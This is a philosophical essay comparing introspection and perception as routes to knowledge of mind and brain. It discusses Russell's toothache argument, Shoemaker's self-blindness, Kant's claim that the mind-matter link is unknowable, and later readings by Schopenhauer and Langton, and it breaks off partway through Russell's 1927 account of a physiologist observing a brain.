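# Introspection and Perception as Routes to Knowledge of Mind and Brain: Kant, Russell and the Claim That Their Link Is Unknowable

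## How the sufferer and the dentist know about the same toothache

People find out about conscious life by two routes, introspection and perception. Introspection is how a person finds out about their own current conscious states, and nobody else can use it on those states. Perception is finding out about things through the senses, which includes seeing a table, hearing a car, and looking at a brain, either directly in an operating theatre or with a scanner. An experience is a conscious state considered as what it is like for the person who has it, such as a pain or the look of a red wall.

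A person's experiences depend in some way on that person's brain. What we learn about a pain by having it looks nothing like what we learn about a brain by examining it, and philosophers have argued for centuries over whether we could ever understand how the two are connected. Immanuel Kant in 1781, Bertrand Russell in 1927 and Colin McGinn in 1989 each concluded that we cannot know something about this connection, but they disagreed about what. Psychologists have also found that people make mistakes about their own minds, some of them large, which complicates the question.

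In *Philosophy* (published in Britain as *An Outline of Philosophy*), Russell (1927) uses a toothache to argue against John B. Watson, the American psychologist who founded behaviourism and held that psychology should study only what any observer can see. Russell imagines Watson saying that there is nothing private about a toothache, since the dentist can know that the patient has one by finding a cavity.

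Russell is willing to suppose that dentistry will one day be so good that the dentist always knows when a patient has a toothache. Even so, he thinks, the dentist's knowledge will have a different character from the patient's. The dentist has to reason that this tooth has a cavity of a certain kind, that people with such cavities feel pain of a certain kind, and that this patient is therefore in pain. Nobody could have established the second premise just by looking into mouths. Somebody had to ask people with such cavities what they felt, and they had to tell the truth. Outside observation can establish only that people with cavities *say* they have toothache. Russell remarks that if saying were the same as having, we could cure toothache by not talking about it.

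A defender of Watson could reply that the toothache may simply be a state of the body, in which case an outsider with good enough instruments could observe it. Russell neither accepts nor denies that toothache is a bodily state. He answers that the dentist would still need to know what the word "toothache" stands for, and that the dentist learned this from personal experience. No amount of dental science would teach it to someone who had never felt one. So if toothache is a state of the body, Russell says, it is one that only the sufferer can perceive.

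He reaches this conclusion a little too quickly. Someone who has had earaches but no toothaches could probably come quite close, by analogy, to knowing what a toothache is like. More seriously, if the toothache is a state of the body, the dentist may well be looking straight at it and only failing to recognise it as an ache. Much of the later debate about pain and the brain depends on this difference between seeing a thing and knowing it under a particular description.

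### How the two routes differ

Russell points out that another man, such as a dentist, can see the hole in his tooth, but "he cannot feel my toothache". He explains the difference by how the effects of events spread. The effects of ordinary speech spread in all directions, so several people can react to it, whereas speech into a telephone from a soundproof box reaches only one listener. Events inside a body are like the telephone call, because their effects travel mainly along nerves to a single brain. On this account, pain is private because of how the body is connected to the brain, which is not especially mysterious.

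The dentist examines the tooth by eye, perhaps with a probe, and infers that it hurts. The sufferer knows about the pain without inferring it from behaviour such as clutching their jaw, and without turning a sense organ on it. The tooth's nerve endings help to produce the pain, but the sufferer doesn't use them to inspect it. Russell would add that the dentist's seeing is less direct than it seems, because light from the tooth has to cause an event in the dentist's brain. He based his argument about the physiologist who looks at a living brain on that point.

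A second dentist can locate the cavity with a mirror and a ruler. The ache also seems to have a location, somewhere in the lower jaw, but a person can feel pain in one place when the trouble is in another. A man whose leg has been amputated may still feel pains in it. Russell says that he really does feel them, and is wrong only in believing that they come from the leg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) makes the same distinction using a pain in the toe. I can judge by introspection that I have a pain that feels as if it were in my toe. If I judge that something is pinching the toe, I am making a further judgement, about my body.

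Russell distinguishes the private space of a person's experience, in which things have an up and down and a left and right, from the public space of physics. The ache has its felt position in private space. Russell believed that in public space the ache is inside the head, but sufferers don't learn this from having the ache.

The two routes also yield different concepts. The dentist gets the concepts of enamel, decay and nerve, along with sizes and causes, by looking. Having the ache and attending to it gives the sufferer a concept of *that* sort of hurting, which philosophers call a phenomenal concept. People had such concepts long before anyone understood teeth. Russell argues more generally that we could never have discovered which bodily changes go with pleasant and unpleasant things unless we already knew which things were pleasant. Equally, the sufferer will learn nothing about enamel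 by concentrating on the ache, however long.

The sufferer and the dentist are also open to different errors. The dentist may mistake a stain for a cavity, find a cavity that happens not to hurt, or believe a patient who is lying. A colleague who looks at the same tooth can help correct most of these errors. The sufferer may be wrong about the cause of the pain or about which tooth is to blame. As for whether the sufferer can be wrong about being in pain at all, Russell says only that nothing is known that tends to show we lack the percepts we think we have, so long as we are prudent in treating them as signs of outside things. By a percept he means the event that occurs in a perceiver who sees, hears or feels something. He had once taken so much quinine that he heard a nurse rustling a newspaper as a scuttle of coals spilling on the floor. There were no coals, but he did hear a loud noise.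 Russell was describing the evidence as it stood in 1927, without proving that error is impossible, and later experiments on the edge of the visual field have cast doubt on his claim.

Russell also thinks that outside evidence can support introspection. He imagines someone who smells asafoetida, a foul-smelling resin, finds it disgusting, and then wonders, having read some psychoanalysis, whether this disgust is secretly love. The person can check by making others smell it. Friends and children express their disgust, and chimpanzees show theirs without words. Russell says the conclusion that the stuff smells unpleasant then has the same kind of certainty as the facts on which physics rests.

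### Whether introspection is itself a kind of perception

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers agree that introspection must at least yield judgements only about one's own mind, and only about what is going on in it now or was a moment ago. They disagree about what else it requires. The word comes from the Latin for looking into, and some philosophers insist that introspection must likewise detect a state that was already there, as eyes detect a tree. Most of the disagreement between the main accounts is about whether it does.

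On the inner-sense view, introspection is a kind of perception. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the mind perceives its own operations by something "very like" a sense, which we might properly call "internal Sense". Kant used a similar phrase, inner sense, for a more troubling purpose. In 1968 David Armstrong gave the modern version, describing introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain". On his account, the pain is one brain state and the awareness of it is another, and the pain causes the awareness when introspection works properly.

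Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich later proposed a mechanism for how we know our own beliefs. Suppose that to have a belief is to have a sentence stored in a "belief box". A monitoring device copies the sentence, writes "I believe that" in front of it, and puts the result back in the box. They thought that a similar but more complicated device turns percepts into beliefs about percepts, though they left the details open.

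This view leaves the most room for error. If the ache and the awareness of it are separate states with a causal link between them, a stroke or a neurosurgeon might break that link. A person could then judge that they have a toothache when they have none, or have one without being aware of it. How often this happens would be a question for experiment, as it is with errors of eyesight.

Critics reply that introspection has no organ that we can point at things and no appearance of its own. A red wall looks a certain way to me, but when I notice how it looks, I do not experience a second appearance. Defenders of inner sense mostly concede both points and keep their view. This seems reasonable, since our sense of where our limbs are has no organ that we point at things either.

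The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker raised a deeper objection. Shoemaker (1996), in *Self-knowledge and “inner sense.” Lecture II*, rejects the idea, which he labels Cartesian, that the mind is transparent to itself, so that we are aware of every mental state we have. He also rejects the idea that mental facts are as independent of our introspecting them as physical facts are of our perceiving them. The inner-sense view depends on this second idea, which Shoemaker tries to refute with a thought experiment.

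Shoemaker reasons that if introspection were a sense, somebody could lack it, as some people lack sight. Such a person would be "self-blind". In a passage quoted in *Shoemaker on self-blindness* (Byrne and Paul, 2015), he says that the self-blind person can conceive of pains and beliefs as well as anyone, and can find out about their own by watching how they behave or by studying their own nervous system. They lack only introspective access. Shoemaker also supposes that they have normal intelligence and rationality. He then argues that no such person is possible, from which it would follow that introspection is not a sense.

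Russell used the case of pain against Watson, and *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) lays out the steps of Shoemaker's argument about it. Shoemaker allows that a wounded soldier may not notice a pain until the battle is over, because the soldier's distraction is only a lapse, whereas self-blindness would be a total lack of access. The next question is whether a self-blind man would find his pains unpleasant.

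If a man finds his pains unpleasant without knowing it, he will walk to the cupboard for an aspirin and be unable to say why, and we will begin to doubt whether he is acting at all. If the pains are unpleasant but he does not find them so, then "his pains hurt, but they don't hurt him", a line that Shoemaker calls nonsense and that MIT's seminar handout *Rationalism* (2015) picks out for discussion. The remaining option is that the states are not unpleasant in any way, and then they hardly count as pains.

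Shoemaker has a different argument for belief, about a rational but supposedly self-blind man named George. Saying things like "It's raining but I don't believe it is", a kind of sentence that the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous as a paradox, might give George away. But because he is rational, he sees that the sentence is improper and avoids it. He also works out that he should answer "Do you believe that it's raining?" exactly as he would answer "Is it raining?" If he continues in this way, nothing he says or does will distinguish him from the rest of us, so Shoemaker concludes that it would be absurd to call him self-blind.

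Byrne and Paul object that Shoemaker may have described only a good way of *faking* self-knowledge. People with red-green colour blindness use other cues to apply the words "red" and "green", so successfully that nobody discovered the condition until 1798, but this does not show that the rest of us lack colour vision.

They also doubt that George could keep up the performance. Suppose the cat has come in soaked and the forecast is for rain, but George observes himself setting out with a bundle of important papers and no umbrella. His evidence indicates both that it is raining and that he does not believe it is. Shoemaker answers that George must count his evidence about the weather as evidence about his beliefs. But having that evidence means believing that the cat is wet, so George can count it only if he already knows what he believes, which cannot be assumed of a self-blind man. Kind (2003),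 in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, makes a related objection, that Shoemaker conflates knowing about one's own mind with being introspectively aware of it. George might know a great deal about his own mind without any introspective awareness of it.

Shoemaker's critics have the stronger case about belief, but he is on firmer ground about pain, because it is very hard to make sense of an agony that bothers nobody. Still, this links being in pain only to minding it, and judging *that one is in pain* is a further step. A dog with a bad tooth minds the pain but, as far as anyone knows, has no beliefs about its own mental states. The dog is not a counterexample to Shoemaker's claim, which covers only creatures that have the concept of pain, but the *Guide* raises the question of whether his result then concerns the nature of pain or only what it takes to have the concept.

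Even if he is right, people could still be mistaken about their pains on particular occasions, because his conclusion rules out only a creature that misses all of its pains. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, counts the argument as one way to support "constitutive" theories, which hold that a person's states of mind and their beliefs about those states depend on one another in a way that is more than causal.

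### Acquaintance and transparency

Russell gave an older account in a 1911 paper, later reprinted in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*. He defines acquaintance as a "direct cognitive relation" between a person and a thing, meaning that the thing is simply present to the person. He contrasts this with knowledge by description, as when I know that the candidate who gets the most votes will win, without knowing who that is. The sufferer is acquainted with the ache, while the dentist knows it only by description, as "the pain that this cavity is causing".

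In 1911 Russell put introspective knowledge "exactly on a level" with knowledge from sight and hearing, because both involve acquaintance. A person who looks at a tooth is acquainted with a patch of colour, but no one is acquainted with the physical tooth. So the dentist is acquainted with a dark patch, and knows both the cavity and the patient's pain by description. Russell never quite gave up this view. In the 1927 book he holds that physics and psychology both rest on what he now calls self-observation, meaning whatever a person can perceive about themselves that others, however placed, cannot.

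In one sense, acquaintance leaves no room for error, because only a judgement can be false and being presented with an ache is not a judgement. By 1912 Russell held that someone who sees a colour knows the colour itself perfectly and completely, and that no further knowledge of it is possible even in theory. But when the sufferer thinks "this is a toothache", they are classing the ache with others they remember, and that judgement could be wrong.

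Some later philosophers have tried to close this gap by making the experience part of the judgement. David Papineau compares such a judgement to a quotation, "the experience: ___", with the experience itself filling the blank. This makes the judgement safer from error, but David Chalmers concedes of his own version that a judgement made partly of an ache lasts only as long as the ache, and so is of limited use for generalising or for telling anyone about it.

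On the transparency view, we learn what we believe by thinking about the world rather than by looking into our minds. Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, observed in 1982 that if someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I attend to the same facts I would consult if asked whether there will be one. Alex Byrne turned this into a rule: if P, believe that you believe that P. He compares it with the rule that if the doorbell rings, you should believe that someone is at the door.

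Byrne's rule is safer than the one about the doorbell. If I mistakenly think it is raining and apply the rule, I still correctly conclude that I believe it is raining, because I could not have applied the rule without believing it. But I cannot use the rule to detect a belief that does not come to mind when I consider the question, and people may well have many such beliefs.

The view is less secure for sight. In a much-cited passage, Gilbert Harman predicted that anyone who looks at a tree and tries to attend to their visual experience will find only features of the tree. Critics point to blurred vision and to the small lights people see when they press on their eyes, neither of which seems to be a feature of any external object.

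A toothache fits this view worst. A defender can say that pain is itself a perception of damage to the body, so attending to the ache is attending to the tooth. That may work for an ordinary cavity, but it is awkward for a man who feels pain in an amputated leg, because there is no leg for him to attend to.

### Privacy, directness and infallibility

These accounts help separate three ideas that people often confuse when they say we know our own minds best. A route to knowledge is private if only one person can use it to learn about a given thing. It is direct if it involves no inference. It is infallible if the judgements it yields cannot be false.

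The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops a comparison from the philosopher Crispin Wright, in which a person takes a turn looking into a kaleidoscope. For the moment nobody else can see the pattern, and the viewer does not infer it. But the viewer may be colour-blind without knowing it, or miscount the sides of a figure, and somebody who knows how the toy is built may be able to correct them. So knowledge can be both private and direct without being infallible. Seeing a table is direct but not private, since other people can see it too. Byrne's rule works only on one's own beliefs and is very nearly error-proof, yet it proceeds by a sort of inference.

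Infallibility also differs from what philosophers call incorrigibility, which means that nobody else could ever show the judgement to be false. A sufferer's judgement might be incorrigible merely because nobody has a better instrument for checking it, even if it could be wrong. Nor does infallibility mean that I notice every pain, since I might be right every time I judge that I am in pain and still overlook some pains.

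Russell's argument against Watson establishes privacy and makes a good case for directness. Neither that argument nor the puzzle about mind and brain requires infallibility, which Russell did not claim. The puzzle would remain even if people were sometimes wrong about their aches, because it arises from how little the sufferer and the dentist each learn of what the other knows. The dentist could follow the nerve from the tooth into the brain and describe every cell on the way without finding anything that looked like an ache. Likewise, McGinn points out in *An Argument Against Materialism* that we learn nothing about the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that serve as philosophers' stock example, by knowing our own pains.

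Some philosophers make the unknowability claim, that neither introspection nor perception, however much either improves, will ever reveal what links conscious states to brain states. They may be right, or the two kinds of state may be one thing that looks like two only because we know about it in two such different ways.

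## Kant, 1781: inner sense and outer sense both stop at appearances

Immanuel Kant thought that nobody could ever settle which of these is true. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, heavily revised in 1787), he argues that through introspection and perception we learn only how things appear to us, not what they are apart from that. Neither the dentist who examines the nerve nor the patient who attends to the ache learns what underlies these appearances.

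His opponents practised what he calls rational psychology. They hoped to prove from the bare thought "I think", without any observation, that the soul is a lasting substance with no parts, quite unlike a body. This idea appealed to them mostly because a soul without parts could not fall apart at death. In his *Critique*, Kant finds four paralogisms in their work, arguments that are invalid in form even when their premises are true. Their conclusions were that the soul is a substance, that it is simple, that it stays the same person over time, and that it can be certain only of itself, while the existence of bodies remains doubtful. Kant considers these mistakes natural and thinks they continue to tempt even people who have seen through them.

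### What reaches us through the senses

Kant holds that to know an object we need both a concept of it and an intuition, his term for direct awareness of a particular thing. Human beings have intuitions only when things act on their senses. Kant suggests that God could be directly aware of things without being acted on first.

For Kant, outer sense is our capacity to be affected by other things. Through it we are aware of things as outside us and in space, with a shape, size and position. Inner sense is the mind's capacity to be affected by its own states. Through it we are aware of those states as occurring in time, so that one thought follows another or an ache lasts as long as a tune. We never perceive time as an object outside us, or space as something in the mind. A thought about a cavity three millimetres wide, for example, is not three millimetres wide. Through inner sense we observe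 only the soul's changing states, never the soul itself.

Kant then argues that space and time come from us. He says we know with certainty that two straight lines cannot enclose a space. Measurement could never give us that certainty, since it shows only that no exception has turned up so far. He thinks we could know this in advance only if space is the way our sensibility arranges whatever affects it. Bodies conform to geometry because nothing could appear to us as a body without being arranged this way. He makes a similar argument about time.

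It follows that bodies in space and thoughts in time are appearances, or phenomena, meaning things as they come to us through the senses. A thing in itself, or noumenon, is a thing considered apart from how it comes to us, and we know nothing about things considered in that way. Kant distinguishes appearance from illusion. A rose really is red in relation to our sight, whereas the astronomers who once thought Saturn had two handles were wrong.

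Kant agrees that, for the purposes of physics, we can call a rainbow a mere appearance and the raindrops the real thing. But he holds that the drops, their round shape and the space they fall through are also appearances. If he is right, better instruments still show us only appearances, whether a dentist moves from a mirror to a microscope or a neurologist buys a better scanner.

Most of what follows depends on this premise, and Kant's argument for it looks weaker now than it did in 1781. Since Einstein, physicists have described space with a geometry that departs slightly from Euclid's, and they adopted it because of observations. Kant's reasoning also has a gap, which the German philosopher Adolf Trendelenburg pressed in the nineteenth century. Even if space is our way of arranging what we sense, things might also be in space. Someone who rejects Kant's view of space can still accept the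 more modest claim that we know things only through their effects on us, and that claim may be enough to support some of his conclusions.

Kant argues separately that we know even ourselves only as we appear. To become aware of its own contents, the mind has to affect itself. It therefore receives the effects of its own activity through inner sense, and whatever we receive through a sense takes the form that belongs to that sense. The mind intuits itself, he writes, "as it appears to itself, not as it is". Kant admits that it is hard to understand how a subject can observe itself, but says that every theory has this difficulty.

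A toothache fits this account only in part. In the second edition, Kant remarks that feelings of pleasure and pain, and the will, are not knowledge, and he leaves them out of his claim about what we learn through intuition. Presumably, feeling the ache does not by itself give the sufferer knowledge, and inner sense does so only when they notice the ache as a state they are in now and were not in this morning.

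### Thoughts never appear in space, but what underlies matter might think

Kant's most important discussion of mind and matter comes in his reply to the argument that the soul is simple. He calls this argument the Achilles of rational psychology because it stands up so well to scrutiny. If several people each think of one word of a verse, nobody has thought the whole verse. In the same way, the argument goes, a thought could not be spread over the parts of a composite thing, so whatever thinks must have no parts and cannot be a body, since bodies have parts.

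Kant answers that nothing in the concept of a thought rules out many things producing it together, just as the motion of a body is the combined motion of its parts. Experience cannot rule this out either, since experience never shows that something *must* be so. The rational psychologist has only the fact that, whenever I think, I use a single undivided "I". But this "I" stands for "something that thinks", and it is simple only because an idea with no content has no parts.

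Kant makes a similar point about lasting through time. An elastic ball that strikes another like it head-on can pass on its whole motion. He imagines a row of thinking substances, each of which likewise passes its whole state to the next, together with its consciousness of that state. The last one would remember everything that had happened to the others as having happened to itself, though no single substance had lasted throughout. So a person can't tell from the sense of having been the same self all along what underlies that self, or even whether it is one thing.

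Kant then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the soul *is* simple, and concludes that this would not distinguish it from matter.

1. Bodies are appearances of outer sense. Being extended, being solid and having parts are all features of how something appears to us.
2. Thoughts, feelings and desires appear only to inner sense, so we can never find them among the things in space. In this sense the thinking subject is not a body. Kant says that even the commonest understanding has always relied on this argument, and has concluded that souls are quite different things from bodies.
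3. But something affects our outer sense and so causes us to perceive matter and shape. Considered in itself, it has no extension or parts, since these belong only to its appearance.
4. So nothing that we know about bodies prevents this same something from having thoughts.

In that case, Kant says, the same being would be a body in relation to our outer sense and a thinker in itself. Other people could observe signs of its thoughts but not the thoughts themselves. We would no longer have to say that only souls think, and could go back to the ordinary expression that "men think". In the toothache example, what the dentist sees as an inflamed nerve, and a physiologist might see as brain activity, could in itself be something that is in pain.

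Kant then declines to endorse any such hypothesis. He says it is a mistake to ask whether the soul, as it is in itself, is the same kind of thing as matter, because that compares a thing in itself with an appearance. He thinks the soul should instead be compared with whatever lies behind matter, and since we know nothing about that, we cannot say whether the soul differs from it.

Kant denies that inner sense gives us better knowledge than outer sense. His opponents, Descartes among them, assume that I am immediately aware of my own states and can only infer that bodies exist. He replies that I am immediately aware of both, as appearances. He calls the unknown something behind these appearances the transcendental object, and writes that in itself it is neither matter nor a thinking being, but "a ground (to us unknown)" of the appearances from which we get both concepts.

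This does not fit easily with his earlier suggestion that what underlies matter might think. He probably means that we draw our concepts of "matter" and "thinking being" from outer and inner sense, and so have no right to apply either to what lies behind appearances. If so, even the hypothesis that the ground of matter thinks can be stated only loosely.

Kant accepts dualism only about appearances, since bodies and thoughts appear to us in quite different ways. People sometimes cite him in support of a broader dualism because he insists that thoughts are nowhere in space, but he says that materialists, spiritualists and dualists about things in themselves all mistake a difference in how we represent things for a difference in the things. He allows that mind and matter may have a common ground, but he has no evidence that they do and no concept of what it would be like, so he does not hold,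 as people sometimes claim, that they are two sides of a single hidden thing.

### How a movement could cause a thought

Kant explains why it seems baffling that a firing nerve makes a person feel an ache. In space we find only changes of place and forces that tend to produce them, while in ourselves we find thoughts, which have no location, shape or motion. When we try to trace how one causes the other, we can't. The dentist who follows the nerve into the brain has the same problem. McGinn later used Kant's point that our senses present everything in space to argue that we could never perceive what explains consciousness.

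Kant thinks we are baffled by how matter could produce thought because we hypostatise appearances, which means treating the way something appears to us as a thing that exists by itself. We picture moving matter existing just as we perceive it, acting on the mind and somehow producing a thought. For Kant, moving matter is how some unknown thing appears to us, and the motion is "only the appearance of its influence on our senses". The unknown thing produces our experiences, and since we know nothing about it, we have no grounds for being astonished that it can.

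Kant uses this diagnosis against the theories of his time. On the common-sense theory of physical influence, body and mind act on each other. Leibniz instead proposed a pre-established harmony, in which God set up mind and body from the start to run in step without affecting each other. Others thought that God steps in each time to match one to the other. Defenders of both alternatives rejected the common-sense theory because they thought matter was too unlike thought to cause it.

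Kant offers the opponents of physical influence a dilemma. If they agree that matter is only an appearance, they have to show that the unknown thing behind it cannot cause thoughts, and nobody can know what an unknown thing cannot do. If they insist that matter exists by itself just as we perceive it, their own assumption creates the difficulty. Kant does not conclude that physical influence is true. Its usual defenders make the same assumption about matter, so their proof also fails. He calls his objection critical, meaning that it undermines a proof without showing that the conclusion is false.

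The dilemma is effective mainly against people who share Kant's view of space. A materialist who believes that neuroscientists describe the brain more or less as it is will deny that the brain is an appearance of something else, and so still faces the old puzzle about the nerve and the ache. Even a sympathetic reader may feel that Kant has replaced that puzzle with the question of why one unknown thing, or two, should appear so differently to inner and outer sense.

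### The gap that Kant says nobody can fill

Kant agrees that something is left over, and part of it is open to ordinary investigation. We can find out how the appearances of inner sense go together with those of outer sense "according to settled laws", and he says that we can learn much from experience about both. His argument does not rule out a physiologist discovering such a law, for example that a certain ache always accompanies a certain pattern of nerve activity.

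The remaining question for Kant is how a thinking subject can have any outer intuition at all, that is, any awareness of space and of the shapes and motions that fill it. He says that no human being can answer this, and writes, "This gap in our knowledge can never be filled". In his view, we can only mark the gap by attributing outer appearances to the transcendental object as their cause, while admitting that we shall never have any concept of that object.

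Kant explicitly identifies a gap in our understanding of how a thinking being comes to perceive a world in space. Most people today wonder instead why brain activity should feel like anything. Although it is not the gap he describes, Kant's argument does imply that we can never know what underlies a pain and the brain activity that goes with it.

Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi, a German critic, pointed out in 1787 that Kant's solution makes it hard to say what affects our senses. It cannot be the body we perceive, because that is only an appearance, which exists only in our representing it. If we know nothing about the transcendental object, we cannot say that it affects them either. Yet in the passage on the gap, Kant calls this object a "cause" while denying that we have any knowledge of it.

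In the second edition Kant rewrote the whole chapter and shortened his treatment of soul and body to a paragraph near the end. He keeps the central idea that the two kinds of object differ only in that one "appears outwardly to the other", and that what underlies matter may not be so different in character from the soul. He says this removes the difficulty. But the question that remains is now how any substances at all can interact, and he places it outside psychology and all human knowledge.

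In the new version, Kant also argues against both materialists and spiritualists. Materialists cannot explain the thinking self, he says, because the "I" that thinks is simple and nothing real in space is simple. Spiritualists cannot show that the self is a substance, because they would need to find something permanent through inner sense, and nothing in inner sense is permanent. Kant concludes that we cannot tell whether we could exist as thinking beings without bodies.

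### Whether thoughts really come one after another

Kant's claim that we know ourselves only as appearances met resistance before he wrote the *Critique*. He first proposed that time is merely our way of perceiving in a dissertation of 1770, and before the end of that year two leading German philosophers wrote to him to object. Bader's *Self-knowledge in §7 of the Transcendental Aesthetic* describes their letters and Kant's response.

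Johann Heinrich Lambert, a mathematician and philosopher, argued that if changes are real then time is real, and that even an idealist, who doubts that bodies exist, has to admit that his own ideas begin and end. Moses Mendelssohn added that finite minds think of one thing after another, and that because God and other people can think about these minds as objects, the succession in them must be an objective fact.

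The objection is strong. A patient's tooth throbs, the dentist gives an injection, and the throbbing stops. The tooth, the needle and the dentist may be only appearances, but it seems much harder to say the same of the fact that the pain came before the relief. If my experiences seem to me to change, isn't something changing, namely how things seem?

In a letter of 1772, Kant called Lambert's objection the most fundamental that anyone could raise against his doctrine, but in the *Critique* he says that it is easy to answer. He grants the whole argument and agrees that time is certainly real, as the form in which we are aware of ourselves. I can say that my representations follow one another, but this means only that I am aware of them as following one another. A being that could know me without my kind of inner sense might know the same states and find no time in them.

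Kant also suggests why the objection occurs to everyone. People have long heard arguments that bodies might be illusions, so they are willing to think of space as something we contribute. They will not say the same about time because they suppose they are directly aware of their own states. Kant replies that the two cases are alike, since we should not doubt that there are inner and outer appearances but do not know what lies behind either.

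Bader sees a problem with this account unless more is said. If my representations are not really in time and I only represent them as being in time, I must do so through further representations. If those are in time, time is real after all. If they are not, I need yet more representations to explain why they seem to be, and so on without end. Space does not raise this problem, because a representation of something spatial need not be spatial itself.

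Bader thinks Kant can avoid this problem by distinguishing a mental state from what it represents. A timeless state could represent a sequence, much as a single sentence can report that one event came before another. On this reading, I am aware only of what my states represent, not of the states themselves, and I can be aware of a succession without my states of awareness occurring one after another.

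That seems consistent, but it is extremely hard to believe. It means that, in the states underlying the patient's pain and relief, the relief did not really come after the pain. Kant's only reason for thinking so is his earlier argument that time is a form of our sensibility, and readers who doubted that argument will find Lambert's premise more certain than any of Kant's. Even if Kant is wrong about time, a conscious state might differ from how it seems to the person who has it, and the American philosopher Derk Pereboom has used a version of this idea to defend physicalism.

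### Schopenhauer's way in through the will

Arthur Schopenhauer, who considered himself Kant's true successor, accepted that perception never gets us to things in themselves. He begins his 1844 chapter *On the Possibility of Cognizing the Thing in Itself* by describing cognition as a complicated physiological process that produces an image in an animal's brain. Such an image can relate only very indirectly to something so different from the animal. But he thought Kant had overlooked an exception, because each of us is also a thing in itself. He compares the thing in itself to a fortress that nobody can storm from outside but that has a secret passage, which we are already in.

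Schopenhauer says that we find will there, using the word broadly enough to cover wanting, fearing and feeling pain as well as deciding. When I lift my arm, I see it go up and am also aware of willing it. According to Schopenhauer, the willing and the movement are a single act that I know in two ways, so the willing does not cause the movement. He later concluded, by analogy with this one case, that the whole of nature is will too.

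Schopenhauer's answer to Kant is more cautious than his reputation suggests. He says that our awareness of our own will is free of the forms of space and of cause and effect, but still subject to the form of time and the division between knower and known. We therefore know our will only in its separate acts, one after another, and never as a whole. This awareness brings us much closer to the thing in itself without fully revealing it. He concedes that nobody can say what the will may be apart from its appearing to us as will.

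Schopenhauer's concession grants most of Kant's position. If whatever I know through inner sense comes to me in time, then by Kant's standards it is an appearance, even if it has fewer forms. Schopenhauer would say that it is much closer to the thing in itself than a perceived body is, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge that without knowing the thing in itself.

Others before him had looked inward for what perception leaves out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* compares him with Hindu thinkers who held that the senses cannot reach the ultimate reality, Brahman, but that people can grasp it by meditating on their own innermost nature.

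### Langton's reading: ignorance of intrinsic properties

In a 1998 book, the philosopher Rae Langton proposed an interpretation of Kant that doesn't rely on the claim that space and time are our contribution. In her lecture *Three Kantian Theses*, she explains that things in themselves are substances considered as having intrinsic properties, roughly those a thing could have even if nothing else existed. Phenomena are the same substances' relational properties, such as their power to attract or repel other things. On her reading, when Kant says that we are ignorant of things in themselves, he means that we don't know their intrinsic properties.

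She wanted to answer the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, who could find no argument for Kant's step from the claim that we know things only when they affect us to the claim that we do not know them as they are. One might think that being affected by something is an excellent way of finding out about it.

Langton finds the missing premise in a work Kant wrote in 1755. Kant argued there that if God created substances with all their intrinsic properties and did nothing more, they would not interact. God would have to add their relations separately. Whittle (2006), in *On an Argument for Humility*, restates the reasoning in terms of laws of nature. If the laws had been different, a thing with the same intrinsic properties would have had different powers, so its powers do not reduce to its intrinsic properties.

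We know things only in so far as they affect us, and they affect us through their powers. Those powers are something over and above their intrinsic properties, so we never know the intrinsic properties.

This reading provides a good reply to Jacobi. We can know that there are things in themselves, since powers must belong to something, and that these things affect us, without knowing what they are like intrinsically. On this reading, even people who think that space is perfectly real can accept Kant's conclusion. Langton calls the position "epistemic humility, rather than idealism" in her *Reply to Lorne Falkenstein*.

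Lorne Falkenstein doubts that it is Kant's. Langton cites a passage in which Kant criticises Leibniz for thinking that our senses give us a confused knowledge of things in themselves. Falkenstein (2001) points out in *Langton on Things in Themselves* that Kant's stated reason is that our senses tell us about relations in space and time, which depend on our own constitution and would disappear without a perceiving subject. Kant does not mention the principle of 1755. Falkenstein's reading seems right, at least for the most important passages in the *Critique*.

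That leaves open whether the argument works, whoever it belongs to. James Van Cleve, another Kant scholar, objects that it is incomplete, because we can sometimes learn about one thing from another that does not reduce to it. Smoke does not reduce to fire, for example, but people use it to find fires. Langton needs a further reason to think that we can learn nothing from powers about the things that have them. It would help if the same intrinsic properties could go with quite different powers, since powers would then be a poor guide to those properties.

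Her argument is also more convincing about bodies than about minds. Physicists describe an electron by how it pushes and pulls on other things, and it is fair to wonder what the electron is like apart from these effects. Kant thought that through inner sense, too, we learn only about relations, such as one state coming before another or lasting longer. But a toothache that starts at noon and ends at two also hurts in its own way, and the way it hurts does not look like a relation to anything.

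Kant thought that Leibniz had built on this, and he reconstructs Leibniz's reasoning in a passage that Langton quotes in *The Path to Kantian Humility*. Substances must have some inner nature, which cannot consist in place, shape or motion, since all of these are relations. The only inner states we are acquainted with are our own representations, so Leibniz supposed that every simple substance has representations too. Kant rejected the inference, but Russell took up part of the idea in 1927, holding, against Kant, that we do know the intrinsic quality of some physical events, namely those in our own brains that are our percepts.

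## Russell, 1927: the physiologist who looks at a living brain

Russell's best-known example in this area is a physiologist who observes a living brain, something Russell notes had only recently become possible. Russell argues that what the physiologist sees is in the physiologist's own head, though we naturally suppose it is in the patient's.

Light takes a short time to travel from the patient's brain to the physiologist's eye. There it sets off a process along the optic nerve, and the physiologist sees something only when this process reaches his own brain. His seeing is the last in a series of events that began in the patient's head. Each event happens next to the one before it, and Russell thinks it would be a "preposterous kind of discontinuity" if the last one were back where the series began. He concludes that the percept is in the physiologist's head. In *The Analysis of Matter*,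 a more technical book of the same year, he says bluntly that a physiologist who looks at a brain sees part of his own.

Russell (1950), in *Mind and Matter*, goes through the chain again and lists ways to break it. The physiologist will see nothing if the patient's brain is in the dark, if he shuts his eyes, or if he has a bullet in the visual part of his own brain. The delay between an event and seeing it hardly matters in an operating theatre, but it can be millions of years when someone looks at the sky. Russell thought that adults accept this about stars but forget it about nearby things. When his son was three, Russell showed him Jupiter and said it was larger than the earth. The boy patiently explained that Russell must mean some other Jupiter, because the one he was seeing was quite small.

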